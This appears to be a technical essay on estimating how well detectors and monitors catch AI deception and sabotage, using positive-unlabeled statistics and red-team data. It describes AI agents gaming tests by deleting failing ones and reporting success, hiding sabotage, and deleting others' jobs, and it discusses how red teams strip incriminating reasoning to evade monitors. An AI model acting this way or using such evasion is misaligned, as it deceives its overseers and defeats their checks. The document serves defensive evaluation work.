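Many tests establish what a model believes by asking it in a neutral setting, then count a contradictory answer in another setting as a lie. This works only if the model's belief stays the same when the setting changes. Smith and colleagues tested this by telling Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept calling itself Qwen, and it dropped the claim only after long questioning and convincing evidence, or in response to prompts that resembled jailbreaks. In a MASK scenario, however, Gemini almost always said it was Gemini when they told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself.

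Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest answer. They reject the alternative explanation that Gemini was obeying its system prompt very strictly, because a prompt to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and Gemini gave up the pretense when told to stop. This is evidence for a changed belief but not conclusive, because an instruction to pretend implies that the pretense can end, while "you are Qwen" does not. An evaluator who labeled the Qwen transcripts as lies because Gemini normally calls itself Gemini would be assuming that it still believed it was Gemini, which these results put in doubt.

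### Knowing falsehoods as a narrower target

One way to avoid judging intent is to look only for "knowing falsehoods", as Hollinsworth and colleagues do. By their definition, a transcript contains one if the model's final reply asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false, given everything that came before the reply, including the model's own reasoning. Such a statement counts even if it happens to be true.

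To decide what a model believes, they use three criteria and require only one of them to hold. A model believes a statement in a given context if:

1. The context contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the output of a tool the model has just used.
2. The context contains some pressure or incentive that should push the model to deny the statement, and the model affirms it with high probability once a minimal change removes that pressure. The altered context must not contain a competing incentive.
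3. The model performs well on training data that it could not have learned without taking the statement to be true.

Falsehoods that meet the first criterion are the easiest to label because anyone can check them by reading the transcript. The other two criteria require knowledge of the particular model. In one example, two model organisms deny a hidden goal in identical words, but one is lying and the other is telling the truth.

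This target makes labeling much more consistent. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their training data are wrong. They had a strong model apply a similar definition to the same transcripts, so the figure measures how reliably they applied the definition, not whether it picks out deception. Part of their data starts from MASK, whose scenarios Smith and colleagues suspect are role-play.

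Smith and colleagues had considered this narrower target a year earlier and found that each of their three problems recurs in a new form. A model can learn to produce a false sentence as a reflex. A line of fiction may not assert anything, so it is unclear whether it can be a falsehood. The target also still depends on beliefs, which prompts can change. The Qwen experiment shows how the criteria can conflict. The system prompt is arguably clear evidence that the model is Qwen, so "I am Qwen" is honest by the first criterion. If one instead treats the prompt as pressure, the same sentence is a falsehood by the second criterion, because Gemini calls itself Gemini without the prompt.

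The target also leaves out much of what a company would want to catch. Hollinsworth and colleagues say they do not aim to detect deceptive intent, misleading but true statements, or any other behavior that involves no falsehood. An agent that deletes the failing tests and reports that all remaining tests pass has told the truth. An agent that finds a fatal flaw in an experiment and leaves it out of the report has also, in a sense, told the truth. An agent that quietly corrupts a data file may make no statement about it.

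One workaround for silent sabotage is to add a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and fill in the answer "No" for the agent. If the agent has just worked on a hidden task, that answer is false, and the probe can test whether the model represents it as false. This brings many acts of sabotage back within the definition, but only those that the model represents as something the user didn't ask for. The wording of the question also matters, because an agent that did exactly the analysis it was asked to do, but did it badly on purpose, could answer "No" truthfully.

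An evaluator who adopts the narrower target therefore has to make clear that the recall is for knowing falsehoods, not for all sabotage. Suppose half of all sabotage cases involved no false statement, and a detector missed all of those but caught 90% of the rest. Its recall would be 90% on knowing falsehoods and 45% on sabotage.

### Why "intentionally misaligned" is hard to test

Other evaluators use a broader label, "intentionally misaligned", for any transcript in which the model did something it knew to be against its developers' rules, whether or not it lied. This label covers silent sabotage and works well enough for blatant cases, but it becomes unreliable when a red team tries to beat the detector.

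In an adversarial test, the red team searches for bad transcripts that the detector fails to flag. Someone has to decide whether each candidate really is bad. When the misbehavior is a concrete outcome, such as copying a model's weights to an outside server, the test environment can log whether it happened. Logs don't show whether the agent acted intentionally, so a person has to judge that from the transcript.

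Suppose an agent leaves a security check out of some code after writing in its reasoning that the gap will be useful later. Nearly everyone would call this intentional. The red team's easiest way to get this case past the detector is to remove the incriminating sentence. But a careless, well-meaning agent could also have written the code that remains. If the detector doesn't flag it, the red team can't tell whether it has found a detector failure or an honest mistake. As the red team searches harder, more of its results are ambiguous in this way, because evidence that would convince a judge would usually also alert the detector.

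The red team could keep only the cases on which a panel of experts agrees unanimously. It would then measure recall only on obvious misconduct, so a company worried about subtle sabotage would learn little from the result. Or it could label by outcome, counting every transcript in which the security check is missing, whatever the reason. Those labels would not distinguish malice from error, but they would be hard to dispute.

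Which of these is acceptable depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several from a "strong hope" that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. For the weak hope, they think it may be enough to show that the model carried out the harmful task. For the strong hope, the red team must show that the model held the contrary belief, which is itself a kind of lie detection. The red team can then use only lies that some method can already expose, and those may be easier to detect than the rest. A company can therefore use outcome labels and ignore most of Smith and colleagues' objections if it wants to find damaged work, but not if it wants to claim that its model is not scheming.

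### Correcting recall for wrong labels

Suppose the company in the running example reviews its procedures and concludes that in 40 of its 200 red-team transcripts (20%), the model was playing a saboteur in what it took to be a story. The company decides that this shouldn't count as sabotage, but it doesn't know which 40 transcripts these are. The detector still flagged 180 of the 200.

Jain and colleagues have a formula for this situation. Let m be the share of labeled positives that the detector flags, here 90%, and let β be the share of labeled positives that are truly bad, here 80%. If the wrongly labeled transcripts are a random sample of benign ones, the detector flags them at its false-positive rate f, so that

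m = βr + (1 − β)f

The flag rate in the traffic is still q = πr + (1 − π)f. Solving the two equations for the true recall gives

r = [(1 − π)m − (1 − β)q] / (β − π)

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this is (0.9999 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.001) / (0.8 − 0.0001), or about 112%. Every base rate consistent with the flag count gives nearly the same answer.

Recall can't be more than 100%. Only 160 of the transcripts are real sabotage, but the detector flagged 180, so it flagged at least 20 of the 40 role-play transcripts that were wrongly labeled as sabotage. That is at least half of them, while its false-positive rate on ordinary traffic is at most about 0.1%, and the gap is too large to be chance. If the 20% figure is right, the formula is wrong to assume that the wrongly labeled transcripts are a random sample of benign traffic.

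A model playing a saboteur writes much of what a real saboteur would write, so a detector that reads text or activations is likely to respond to both. Cooney and colleagues report that a published deception probe, with its threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, flagged 73.2% of the deceptive samples in a dataset called Roleplaying. If those samples are only role-play, the probe flags role-play about 73 times as often as it flags ordinary benign text.

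Jain and colleagues tested their method on data that met the assumption by design. They added randomly chosen negatives to the labeled positives, so that 5% or 25% of the labels were wrong. The formula suits random clerical errors like these. If 40 of the company's 200 labeled transcripts were ordinary ones mixed in by accident, a detector with 90% recall would flag about 144 of the 200, and the formula would correctly turn the measured 72% back into 90%.

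### Bounds that don't depend on which labels are wrong

The company can drop the assumption and use the counts alone to bound the detector's recall on the 160 real cases. The detector missed 20 transcripts in all. Recall is lowest, at 87.5% (140 of 160), if all 20 were real sabotage, and highest, at 100%, if all 20 were role-play.

Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, derive the general form of this argument. If at most a share λ of the labels is wrong, then

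(m − λ) / (1 − λ) ≤ r ≤ m / (1 − λ)

where any value below 0 or above 100% is cut off at that limit. They prove that nobody can narrow these bounds without further information. The only input besides the data is λ, and it needs to be only an upper limit on the share of wrong labels. Manski and Horowitz (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, is the published version of this work.

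Here is how the bounds compare with the formula for different shares of wrong labels, when the detector flags 180 of 200 and the base rate is 1 in 10,000:

| Wrong labels | Real cases | Recall by the formula of Jain and colleagues | Bounds on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 94.7% | 89.5% to 94.7% |
| 10% | 180 | 100.0% | 88.9% to 100% |
| 20% | 160 | 112% | 87.5% to 100% |
| 34% | 132 | 136% | 84.8% to 100% |

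The first two rows are more worrying than the last two because, with 5% or 10% of the labels wrong, the formula gives a possible number and the company has no warning that it may be too high. For a detector that rarely flags ordinary traffic, the result is always at or near the best case, because the formula treats almost all the flags as falling on correctly labeled transcripts. If the wrongly labeled transcripts look like sabotage, the detector may have flagged them and missed real sabotage, but the formula counts those flags as real catches.

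All the uncertainty in the 20% row comes from the 20 transcripts that the detector missed. If reviewers can tell role-play from sabotage by reading those 20, the company doesn't need to recheck all 200. For instance, if 8 of the 20 are real sabotage, the recall is 152 out of 160, or 95%.

Wrong labels on this scale don't change the earlier conclusions much. Detector A's recall is between 87.5% and 100%, so its precision at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 is between 8.75% and 10%, instead of 9%. Detector B, which flagged 160 of the same 200 transcripts, has a recall between 75% and 100%, and its flags are still between 1.9 and 2.9 times as likely to be correct as A's. These ranges leave out sampling error and depend on the SCAR assumption that real sabotage in the traffic is like the 160 real cases.

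They also depend on the 20%, which is the hardest number to defend. The objections of Smith and colleagues mostly apply to whole scenarios rather than to a scattered fifth of the transcripts, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction probably does so in most runs of it. If the company knows which scenario the model took for fiction, it can drop those transcripts and calculate recall from the others. But if the model took every scenario the red team wrote for fiction, nearly all the labels could be wrong, and if the share of wrong labels could be as high as 90%, the lower bound on recall is zero.

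## Assumptions about which bad cases get labeled

Even if all 200 red-team transcripts are real sabotage, they may give a misleading estimate of recall. People find or stage some kinds of sabotage more easily than others, and the detector may catch those same kinds more easily. PU researchers deal with this by making an assumption about how bad cases get labeled.

### The labeling propensity

Let x stand for whatever the company has recorded about a transcript, such as the kind of task and the model that did it. The labeling propensity, e(x), is the probability that a bad transcript with features x ends up among the confirmed positives:

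e(x) = Pr(labeled | bad, x)

The average of the propensity e(x) over all bad transcripts is the share of them that have labels, which Bekker and Davis call the label frequency, c. They show that transcripts with features x are e(x)/c times as common among the labeled positives as among all bad transcripts. For example, a type of sabotage that is twice as likely to be labeled as the average bad transcript is overrepresented by a factor of two.

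Red-team transcripts don't come from the traffic, so strictly speaking, no sabotage in the traffic could have been among them. The ratio e(x)/c is still meaningful, because a red team can stage too much of one kind of sabotage and too little of another. For recall, only the relative sizes of the propensities matter.

Under SCAR, e(x) equals c for every bad transcript. The transcripts can still contain different kinds of sabotage. Kumar and Lambert (2023), in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, give an example with two subclasses of positives, in a ratio of 30 to 70 among the labeled ones. SCAR can hold if the unlabeled positives have the same ratio, but not if theirs is 80 to 20. Bekker and Davis consider SCAR often reasonable for case-control data. It is more plausible for a register of patients than for a red team, because the red team chooses what to stage.

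The "selected at random" (SAR) assumption is weaker because it lets the propensity vary, but only with the recorded features. Bekker and Davis mention that patients with severe symptoms are more likely to see a doctor and get a diagnosis. SAR can hold here if the records include severity, because the diagnosed patients are a fair sample of equally severe cases.

The probabilistic-gap assumption is a special case of SAR in which bad cases that look more benign are less likely to be labeled, which seems natural for sabotage. Formally, e(x) rises with the gap, which is the probability that a transcript with features x is bad minus the probability that it is benign. The gap is close to 1 for blatant sabotage and negative for sabotage that looks like the average honest mistake. One method based on this assumption treats unlabeled cases as reliably negative if they look less positive than every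 labeled case. This would be unwise for sabotage, since the best-disguised acts would be among the cases treated as negative.

SAR fails when labeling depends on something nobody recorded. Suppose customers report sabotage only when it costs them money, and the company has no record of their losses. If costly sabotage is also easier to detect, even among transcripts with the same recorded features, recall on the reported cases overstates recall on all sabotage, and adjusting for those features won't correct it. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, say that modeling PU data is impossible in such cases unless the missing variables become available.

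The abbreviation SNAR ("selected not at random") has two meanings in this literature. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) uses it for labeling that violates even SAR. Kumar and Lambert use it for any propensity that isn't constant, which includes everything Bekker et al. call SAR.

### The error in measured recall

When SCAR fails, the resulting error in recall has an exact formula. Among the bad transcripts, let L be 1 for those with a label and 0 for the rest, and let F be 1 for those the detector flags and 0 for the rest. True recall is the average of F. Measured recall is the share of labeled transcripts that the detector flags, which is the average of L × F divided by the average of L. By the definition of covariance, the average of L × F equals the average of L times the average of F, plus the covariance of L and F. Dividing by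 the average of L, which is c, gives

measured recall = true recall + Cov(L, F) / c

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives the same identity for surveys, where L marks the people who responded and F is their answer. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the labels arose, as long as the labeled transcripts really are bad.

Under SCAR, the covariance is zero apart from chance. It can also be zero when SCAR fails, for example if reviewers read only Monday's transcripts but sabotage is equally easy to detect every day. Measured recall is still right in that case. The covariance is positive when the labeled cases are easier for the detector to catch. If the probabilistic-gap assumption holds and the detector also flags whatever looks most suspicious, the covariance can't be negative, so measured recall is at least as high as true recall. A red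 team that deliberately collects cases the detector misses can make the covariance negative, and recall measured on its transcripts would be too low.

Suppose that 70% of bad transcripts are obvious and 30% are subtle. The detector catches 95% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Half of the obvious ones have labels, but only one in twenty of the subtle ones. For 2,000 bad transcripts, the counts are:

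| | Bad | Labeled | Labeled and flagged | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 1,400 | 700 | 665 | 1,330 |
| Subtle | 600 | 30 | 6 | 120 |
| Total | 2,000 | 730 | 671 | 1,450 |

Measured recall is 671 / 730, or about 92%, while true recall is 1,450 / 2,000, or 72.5%. The difference of 19 percentage points equals the covariance between detection and labeling (0.071) divided by the share of sabotage cases that are labeled (0.365). Subtle cases make up 30% of the sabotage but only 4% of the labels.

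Precision is πr/q, so it is overestimated by the same factor as recall, about 1.27. At a flag rate of 0.1% and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the company would report a precision of 9.2% when the true figure is 7.25%. It would expect to miss about 8 of the 100 acts of sabotage in its traffic but would actually miss about 27, most of them subtle. The estimated false-positive rate would be 0.091%, close to the true rate of 0.093%.

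The error also matters when the company compares detectors. Suppose a second detector raises the same number of flags and catches 85% of obvious sabotage and 60% of subtle sabotage. Its true recall is 77.5%, compared with 72.5% for the first detector, but its measured recall is lower, at 84%. The company would choose the worse detector because the labels include so little of the subtle sabotage that the second detector is better at catching.

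Collecting more labels in the same way doesn't help. Meng writes the error as a product of three factors, which here are the correlation between L and F, the square root of (1 − c)/c, and the standard deviation of F. The second factor is large when few bad cases have labels, so even a tiny correlation can cause a large error. In the example, the correlation is 0.33. If both labeling chances were a hundred times lower, the correlation would be only 0.026, but measured recall would still be 19 points too high.

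Meng estimates that in a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, the correlation between responding and saying one would vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. By his calculation, that made 2.3 million responses about as informative as a random sample of 400. As *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out, the correlation can't be estimated from the sample alone. Meng could estimate it because the election results gave the true vote shares, but nobody has a comparable count of the sabotage in the traffic.

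### Recall on different kinds of deception

The evidence suggests that detectors catch some kinds of deception better than others. If they caught all kinds about equally well, the covariance would be close to zero whatever the labeling. Natarajan and colleagues tested a standard probe on ten deception datasets, using Gemma 2 9B. The probe's AUC averaged 0.689, but it was 0.984 on a game in which the model is told to lie and 0.374, worse than guessing, on MASK questions that pressure the model to deny facts it knows.

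These figures are areas under the curve (AUCs), not recall at a fixed threshold, and a low AUC can come from honest answers that score high as well as from lies that score low. For example, when the model played a Boeing spokesperson who was supposed to protect the company's reputation, the probe flagged its truthful answer about software problems as deceptive. Differences in AUC therefore don't translate directly into differences in recall, but it would be surprising if recall were the same across datasets that differ this much.

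Natarajan and colleagues also built a separate probe for each of sixteen types of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and forgery. Picking the best of these for each dataset raised the average AUC to 0.797, but this overstates their performance because the researchers picked them after seeing the results. In a fairer test on newly generated data for each type, the matching probe beat the standard probe in 12 of 16 cases but was among the top three in only 8. The types therefore seem to share some, but not all, of their signal. The experiments used conversations and questions, so they don't show how much recall varies across kinds of sabotage by agents.

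Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the remainder did far better, with an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. This is a reason to expect a positive covariance whenever developers train a detector on the same sort of positives they later test it on. The detector becomes good at detecting the kinds that have labels, and testing it on held-out labeled transcripts doesn't measure how well it detects the kinds without labels.

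*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) provides a closer parallel to red-teaming. Its lie detectors had an AUC of 0.94 for a smaller Llama model and 0.98 for a larger one, on data that mixed two kinds of deceptive response. When the researchers separated the two kinds, the AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00 for responses that the model wrote under an instruction to deceive, and between 0.53 and 0.72 for responses that were deceptive without such an instruction. A red team that gets its positives by instructing models to deceive would see only the higher range.

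*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that standard detectors often fail on new types of lie, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. Reviewers who have only the transcript would also have trouble labeling those lies, which again makes the covariance positive.

Recall at a fixed threshold also varies with the model that is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models that had used an answer key whether they would have given the same answer without it. Across the larger models, one of their probes flagged between 53% and 97% of the lies, with false-positive rates between 0% and 7%. Recall measured on labeled positives that come mostly from one model may therefore not hold for another.

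### Weighting by a known propensity

If the company knows the propensities, it can undo the distortion. Bekker and colleagues note that a labeled case with propensity e stands for 1/e positives, of which all but one have no label. They use these weights to train classifiers, but the same weights correct recall:

recall = (sum of 1/e over labeled transcripts that the detector flags) / (sum of 1/e over all labeled transcripts)

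In the example, each labeled obvious case counts twice and each labeled subtle case counts twenty times. The numerator is 665 × 2 + 6 × 20 = 1,450 and the denominator is 700 × 2 + 30 × 20 = 2,000, which gives the true value of 72.5%.

Reweighting makes the estimate noisier, because much of it depends on a few heavily weighted transcripts. A set of 200 labeled transcripts with the same mix would contain only about 8 subtle ones. If the detector flagged 2 of those 8, the 95% Wilson interval for its recall on subtle sabotage would run from about 7% to 59%. Overall recall could then be from 69% to 84%, even if the recall on obvious sabotage were known exactly.

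Wrong propensities also give a wrong estimate of recall. If the company believed that one in ten subtle cases had a label, instead of one in twenty, it would calculate a recall of 82%. When measuring recall, overrating reviewers' ability to find subtle sabotage is therefore worse than underrating it. But when training classifiers, Bekker and colleagues expect underestimated propensities to do more harm, because the classifier then learns that positives are more common than they are.

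*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) suggests that a hospital might know its propensities from its protocol for testing patients. A company could similarly decide to audit 50% of its coding transcripts and 5% of its research transcripts. But the propensity is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the auditor recognizes the sabotage, and the protocol gives only the first. In the sabotage experiment with 25 auditors, the chance of recognition was far below 100%.

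Rough limits on the propensities still give a range for recall. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) builds on a method by Aronow and Lee that requires only a lowest and a highest possible selection probability. Recall is lowest if every labeled transcript the detector flagged has the highest propensity and every one it missed has the lowest. If the highest is k times the lowest, the true odds of a flag are between 1/k and k times the measured odds. The company's measured recall of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so true recall is between 82% and 95% if k = 2, and between 47% and 99% if k = 10.

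### Estimating an unknown propensity

Without such knowledge, the company would have to estimate the propensity from the data, and the data alone can't supply it. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) gives the relation

Pr(labeled | x) = e(x) × Pr(bad | x)

Only the left side is observable. If 1% of transcripts of some kind are labeled, perhaps 1% are bad and reviewers find them all, or perhaps half are bad and reviewers find one in fifty of them.

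SAR-EM, Bekker and Davis's method for this problem, needs two further assumptions. The first is that labeling depends on only a few features and that the user knows which ones. For example, if reviewers treat coding and research tasks differently but are otherwise even-handed, SCAR holds within each kind of task. The second is that each group defined by those features contains some cases that are certainly positive. Bekker and Davis give the example of a "buy" button, which proves that a web page is commercial. The equivalent here would be for every kind of task to include some sabotage so blatant that no benign transcript resembles it.

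The method trains two models together. One predicts whether a transcript is bad and the other predicts the propensity. It starts by assuming SCAR and then alternates between two steps:

1. For each unlabeled transcript, it calculates the probability that the transcript is bad. If the first model gives a probability p and the second a propensity e, the result is p(1 − e) / (1 − pe).
2. It retrains both models, using these probabilities as weights.

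Under the formula in step 1, a missing label lowers the probability of sabotage more where reviewers find most of it. For a transcript with p = 30%, a missing label lowers the probability to about 18% if the propensity is 50%, but only to 29% if the propensity is 5%.

Bekker and colleagues tested a version of SAR-EM on eight real datasets, after removing labels with known probabilities. It classified new cases significantly better than two methods that assume SCAR. They also report that it recovered the propensities very accurately, with a mean squared error below 0.1 on all but one dataset. But an error of 0.1 would mean estimates were off by about 0.3, which is large for propensities that ranged only from 0.2 to 0.8. Many of the errors were much smaller. The researchers also gave the method the features that governed the labeling, and at least 11% of the cases in each dataset were positive.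 These conditions are very different from sabotage that occurs in 1 in 10,000 cases, with propensities that could vary by a factor of ten or more.

PULSNAR, by Kumar and Lambert, doesn't require the user to name the features behind the labeling. It first trains a classifier to separate labeled from unlabeled cases, then sorts the labeled positives into clusters using the features the classifier relied on most. For each cluster, it estimates what share of the unlabeled cases is of the same kind, then adds these shares to get the total. The method is meant to estimate how common positives are, but a company could also use the shares to weight the detector's recall on each cluster.

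In one test, Kumar and Lambert created equal numbers of labeled positives of five kinds. Among the unlabeled positives, the most common kind was sixteen times as frequent as the rarest. PULSNAR's estimates of the total share of positives among the unlabeled examples were close to the truth. The methods that assume SCAR gave estimates that were too high or too low at some or all of the shares tested.

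PULSNAR assumes that labeling is random among the positives within each cluster and that every kind of unlabeled positive has similar cases among the labeled ones. If the labeled cases lack some kind, the estimated total number of positives may be too low. If SCAR actually holds, the estimate can be too high, because the method always finds at least two clusters and may count the same positives twice. The user therefore has to know beforehand whether SCAR holds. With 200 labeled transcripts, of which 8 are subtle, the clusters would also be very small.

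### A test for SCAR

Teisseyre and colleagues offer a statistical test of whether SCAR holds, which compares the features of the labeled positives with those of all positives. Nobody knows which cases are the positives, so the test builds a substitute:

1. Train a classifier to tell labeled cases from unlabeled ones.
2. Use the base rate to calculate how many positives there should be. Take all the labeled cases and add the unlabeled ones that the classifier scores highest, until the set has that size.
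3. Measure how much the labeled cases differ from the whole set.
4. Give fake labels to randomly chosen members of the set, measure the difference again, and repeat this a few hundred times.
5. Reject SCAR if the real labels differ from the set more than nearly all of the random ones do.

Passing the test is weak evidence for SCAR. In experiments where the chance of a label rose moderately with one feature, the recommended version of the test rejected SCAR in 24% to 100% of runs, depending on the dataset. When labeling depended on a combination of features, it rejected SCAR on one dataset in only 6% of runs, hardly more than the 5% expected if SCAR were true.

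The substitute set is a more serious problem for sabotage. It contains the unlabeled cases that most resemble the labeled ones, so the comparison leaves out subtle sabotage that looks nothing like the labeled cases. The test could therefore pass even if the labeled sabotage isn't typical of all sabotage.

A rejection may not be strong evidence against SCAR either. The test requires the base rate, which the company doesn't have. Teisseyre and colleagues found that the test often rejects SCAR wrongly when the assumed base rate is too high, because negatives enter the set. When sabotage is very rare, negatives could dominate the set even if the assumed base rate is right. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only 90 of detector A's 1,000 flags are correct, and a classifier that ranked transcripts no better could easily fill the set with benign ones.

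### Sabotage that nobody can label

All of these remedies fail for sabotage with a propensity of zero. Suppose reviewers never recognize subtle sabotage, rather than recognizing one case in twenty. The labeled set then has 700 obvious cases, of which the detector flags 665. Weighting can't change the resulting recall estimate of 95%, because there are no subtle cases to weight more heavily. SAR-EM fails too, because the labels would look the same if there were no subtle sabotage. A very low propensity has the same effect when the labeled set happens to contain no subtle cases.

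The company can still put limits on recall. Suppose a share u of bad transcripts can never get a label, and the labeled ones are a fair sample of the rest, on which the detector's recall is r. The detector might miss all of the cases that can't get a label or catch all of them, so its recall on all sabotage is between

(1 − u)r and (1 − u)r + u

With r = 90% and u = 30%, that is between 63% and 93%. The table shows other values of u, with the precision of detector A at a base rate of 1 in 10,000:

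| Share that can't get a label (u) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 9% |
| 10% | 81% to 91% | 8.1% to 9.1% |
| 30% | 63% to 93% | 6.3% to 9.3% |
| 50% | 45% to 95% | 4.5% to 9.5% |

Most of the range lies below the measured recall, because a detector with a measured recall of 90% has little room to do better. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, reviews a large body of work in economics that starts with the range the data alone allow, then adds assumptions step by step and reports how much each one narrows it. The company might assume, for instance, that the detector does no better on sabotage that people can't recognize than on sabotage they can. With u = 30%, this lowers the top of the range from 93% to 90%. If the company also had grounds to believe that the detector catches at least a fifth of the unrecognizable cases, the bottom would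 rise from 63% to 69%.

The labeled transcripts contain no information about u, so the company must choose its value on other grounds. A large value is plausible, because nearly half of the tricks in the sabotage experiment were missed by every auditor. However, a trick that about five people missed may still have some chance of being found.

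## How AI misbehavior comes to be labeled, and which assumptions fit

Whether SCAR or SAR is plausible for a set of confirmed positives depends mostly on how they were found. Companies and researchers stage misbehavior, train models to misbehave, collect reports of problems from staff and users, search transcripts, and check models' written reasoning for stated intent. Many labeled sets mix several of these sources, which favor different cases, so some can raise measured recall while others lower it.

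### Misbehavior that red-teamers stage

A staged case enters the labeled set because someone thought of it, wrote the scenario or instruction, and got a model to carry it out. SCAR is implausible here because none of these steps depends on how often the behavior occurs in real use. SAR is a little more plausible. If the company records the kind of sabotage in each scenario, the detector's recall on each kind may also hold for real cases of that kind. To combine these recalls into an overall figure, the company would still need to know how common each kind is in its traffic.

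In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published figures that show how much depends on the staging. The company runs AI monitors over the transcripts of agents that its staff use, after the agents have acted. The monitor that reads both an agent's input and its output had these results:

| Test set | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behavior | 100% |
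| Agents attempting a hidden side task, with written reasoning | 97% |
| Transcripts that people made in an internal red-teaming exercise | 5 of 5 |
| Medium-effort attacks by an outside red-teamer | 7.5 of 10 strategies |
| The same red-teamer's best strategy | about 0% |
| Internal transcripts showing reckless behavior or a security risk | 5 of 7 |
| Ordinary monitored traffic | 1% |

The outside red-teamer, who worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. Recall was about 0% on the best strategy because the red-teamer was searching for cases that the monitor misses. This is the negative covariance between labeling and detection described earlier, so recall on such cases underestimates recall on ordinary traffic. Anthropic argues that its models would be unlikely to exploit the worst weaknesses without being told about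 them, and reports that the models did not name them when asked to guess. If that is right, the 0% describes a worst case, which would become more relevant if a future model could work out the same strategy.

Red teams that only want examples of misbehavior usually introduce the opposite bias. A model told to misbehave tends to do so openly, and staged transcripts are often shorter and simpler than real ones. On a hard benchmark of 20 transcripts, Anthropic's monitor flagged 87%, but only 63% when a long stretch of ordinary work came first. Because length is recorded, a company can correct for it, for example by comparing staged and real transcripts of similar length. It can correct for subtlety only if someone has found a way to measure it.

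These percentages also count flags, and a flag helps only if a person sees it. GovAI, a research center on AI governance, points out in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that later filters can discard transcripts the monitor flagged. It recommends that companies report what share of synthetic attacks reaches human reviewers and what share of those the reviewers escalate. Multiplying the two gives the recall of the whole process. If a detector flags 90% of sabotage, a filter keeps 80% of those flags and reviewers escalate 70% of the sabotage they read, the process catches about 50%. GovAI also asks companies to report how much of each type of traffic they monitor and how long detection takes. It recommends that synthetic attacks resemble those a misaligned model might make, since otherwise the shares reported for reviewers and escalation mean little.

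Anthropic's April report contains a small test of this kind. Researchers put the five internal red-team transcripts into a day's traffic, and the filter passed on four of them while discarding 95% of all the monitor's flags. The ratio r/q therefore rises from 100 for the monitor alone to 1,600 for the monitor and filter together, but the filter loses one case in five. With only five transcripts, the 95% Wilson interval for the share that the filter passes on runs from about 38% to 96%. Anthropic's August 2026 report, as the blogger thezvi (2026) summarizes it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the filter cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but lost many true positives, in two cases most of them.

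### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers who build model organisms choose a behavior, train it into a model and check that the training worked. SCAR is easy to satisfy within one organism, because researchers can label a random sample of its bad transcripts. But that sample may not represent the misbehavior of a model that came to misbehave by accident. SAR doesn't solve this problem, because every labeled transcript comes from a model that someone deliberately trained to misbehave. Researchers therefore can't tell from the labels whether deliberate training makes the misbehavior different.

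A second Anthropic monitor, which reads only what an agent writes, flagged three out of three such organisms. Their developers had trained them to undermine Anthropic but had not explicitly trained them to conceal it. Each organism can produce thousands of transcripts, but three organisms provide only three observations of whether the monitor works on a new model. They are not independent draws from the models one cares about, and even if they were, the 95% interval for the monitor's detection rate would start at about 44%.

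Organisms that hide their behavior well are harder to use as confirmed positives. Smith and colleagues point out that models trained to lie often make little effort to hide it, so asking them whether they lied works very well. Researchers can train a model to conceal more, but then they have trouble confirming that it holds the belief it denies. The organisms that pass this check mostly reveal the hidden belief somewhere in their behavior, which may make them easier to detect than a model that never reveals it.

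Another technique is to train a model on many invented documents in which a claim is true, so that it believes the claim and can then lie about it. Smith and colleagues cite research that found this works for some beliefs and fails for others, particularly implausible ones. Models trained this way will therefore tend to lie about plausible things.

The developers of a model organism also know which conditions make it misbehave. Anthropic describes one that its audit failed to detect because the model misbehaved only under conditions that did not arise in the company's current internal use. The monitoring did detect the behavior when it occurred. Researchers who know the right conditions can produce as many positives as they like from such a model. If a model had acquired the same behavior by accident, nobody would know which conditions to test, and the behavior's labeling propensity would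 be close to zero until someone happened to trigger it.

Recall measured on model organisms is therefore probably higher than recall on real misbehavior for monitors that read text, though for probes it could also be lower. Smith and colleagues think a detector that works perfectly on strategic deception might not respond to a trained reflex, and many organisms may have learned only a reflex.

### Cases that staff or users notice

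People report an agent's misbehavior when they see it, understand it and care enough to tell someone. SCAR clearly fails, because it assumes that all misbehavior is equally likely to be labeled. SAR probably fails too, because it assumes that the chance of a label depends only on what is in the transcript, which may not show whether anyone saw, understood or cared about the misbehavior.

Whether anyone discovers a case of misbehavior can depend on how visible its effects are. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the agent had slightly altered the results of those jobs instead, perhaps nobody would have noticed. Anthropic also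 learns about strange behavior from users' emails, thumbs-down clicks and social media posts, but users too can report only what they notice.

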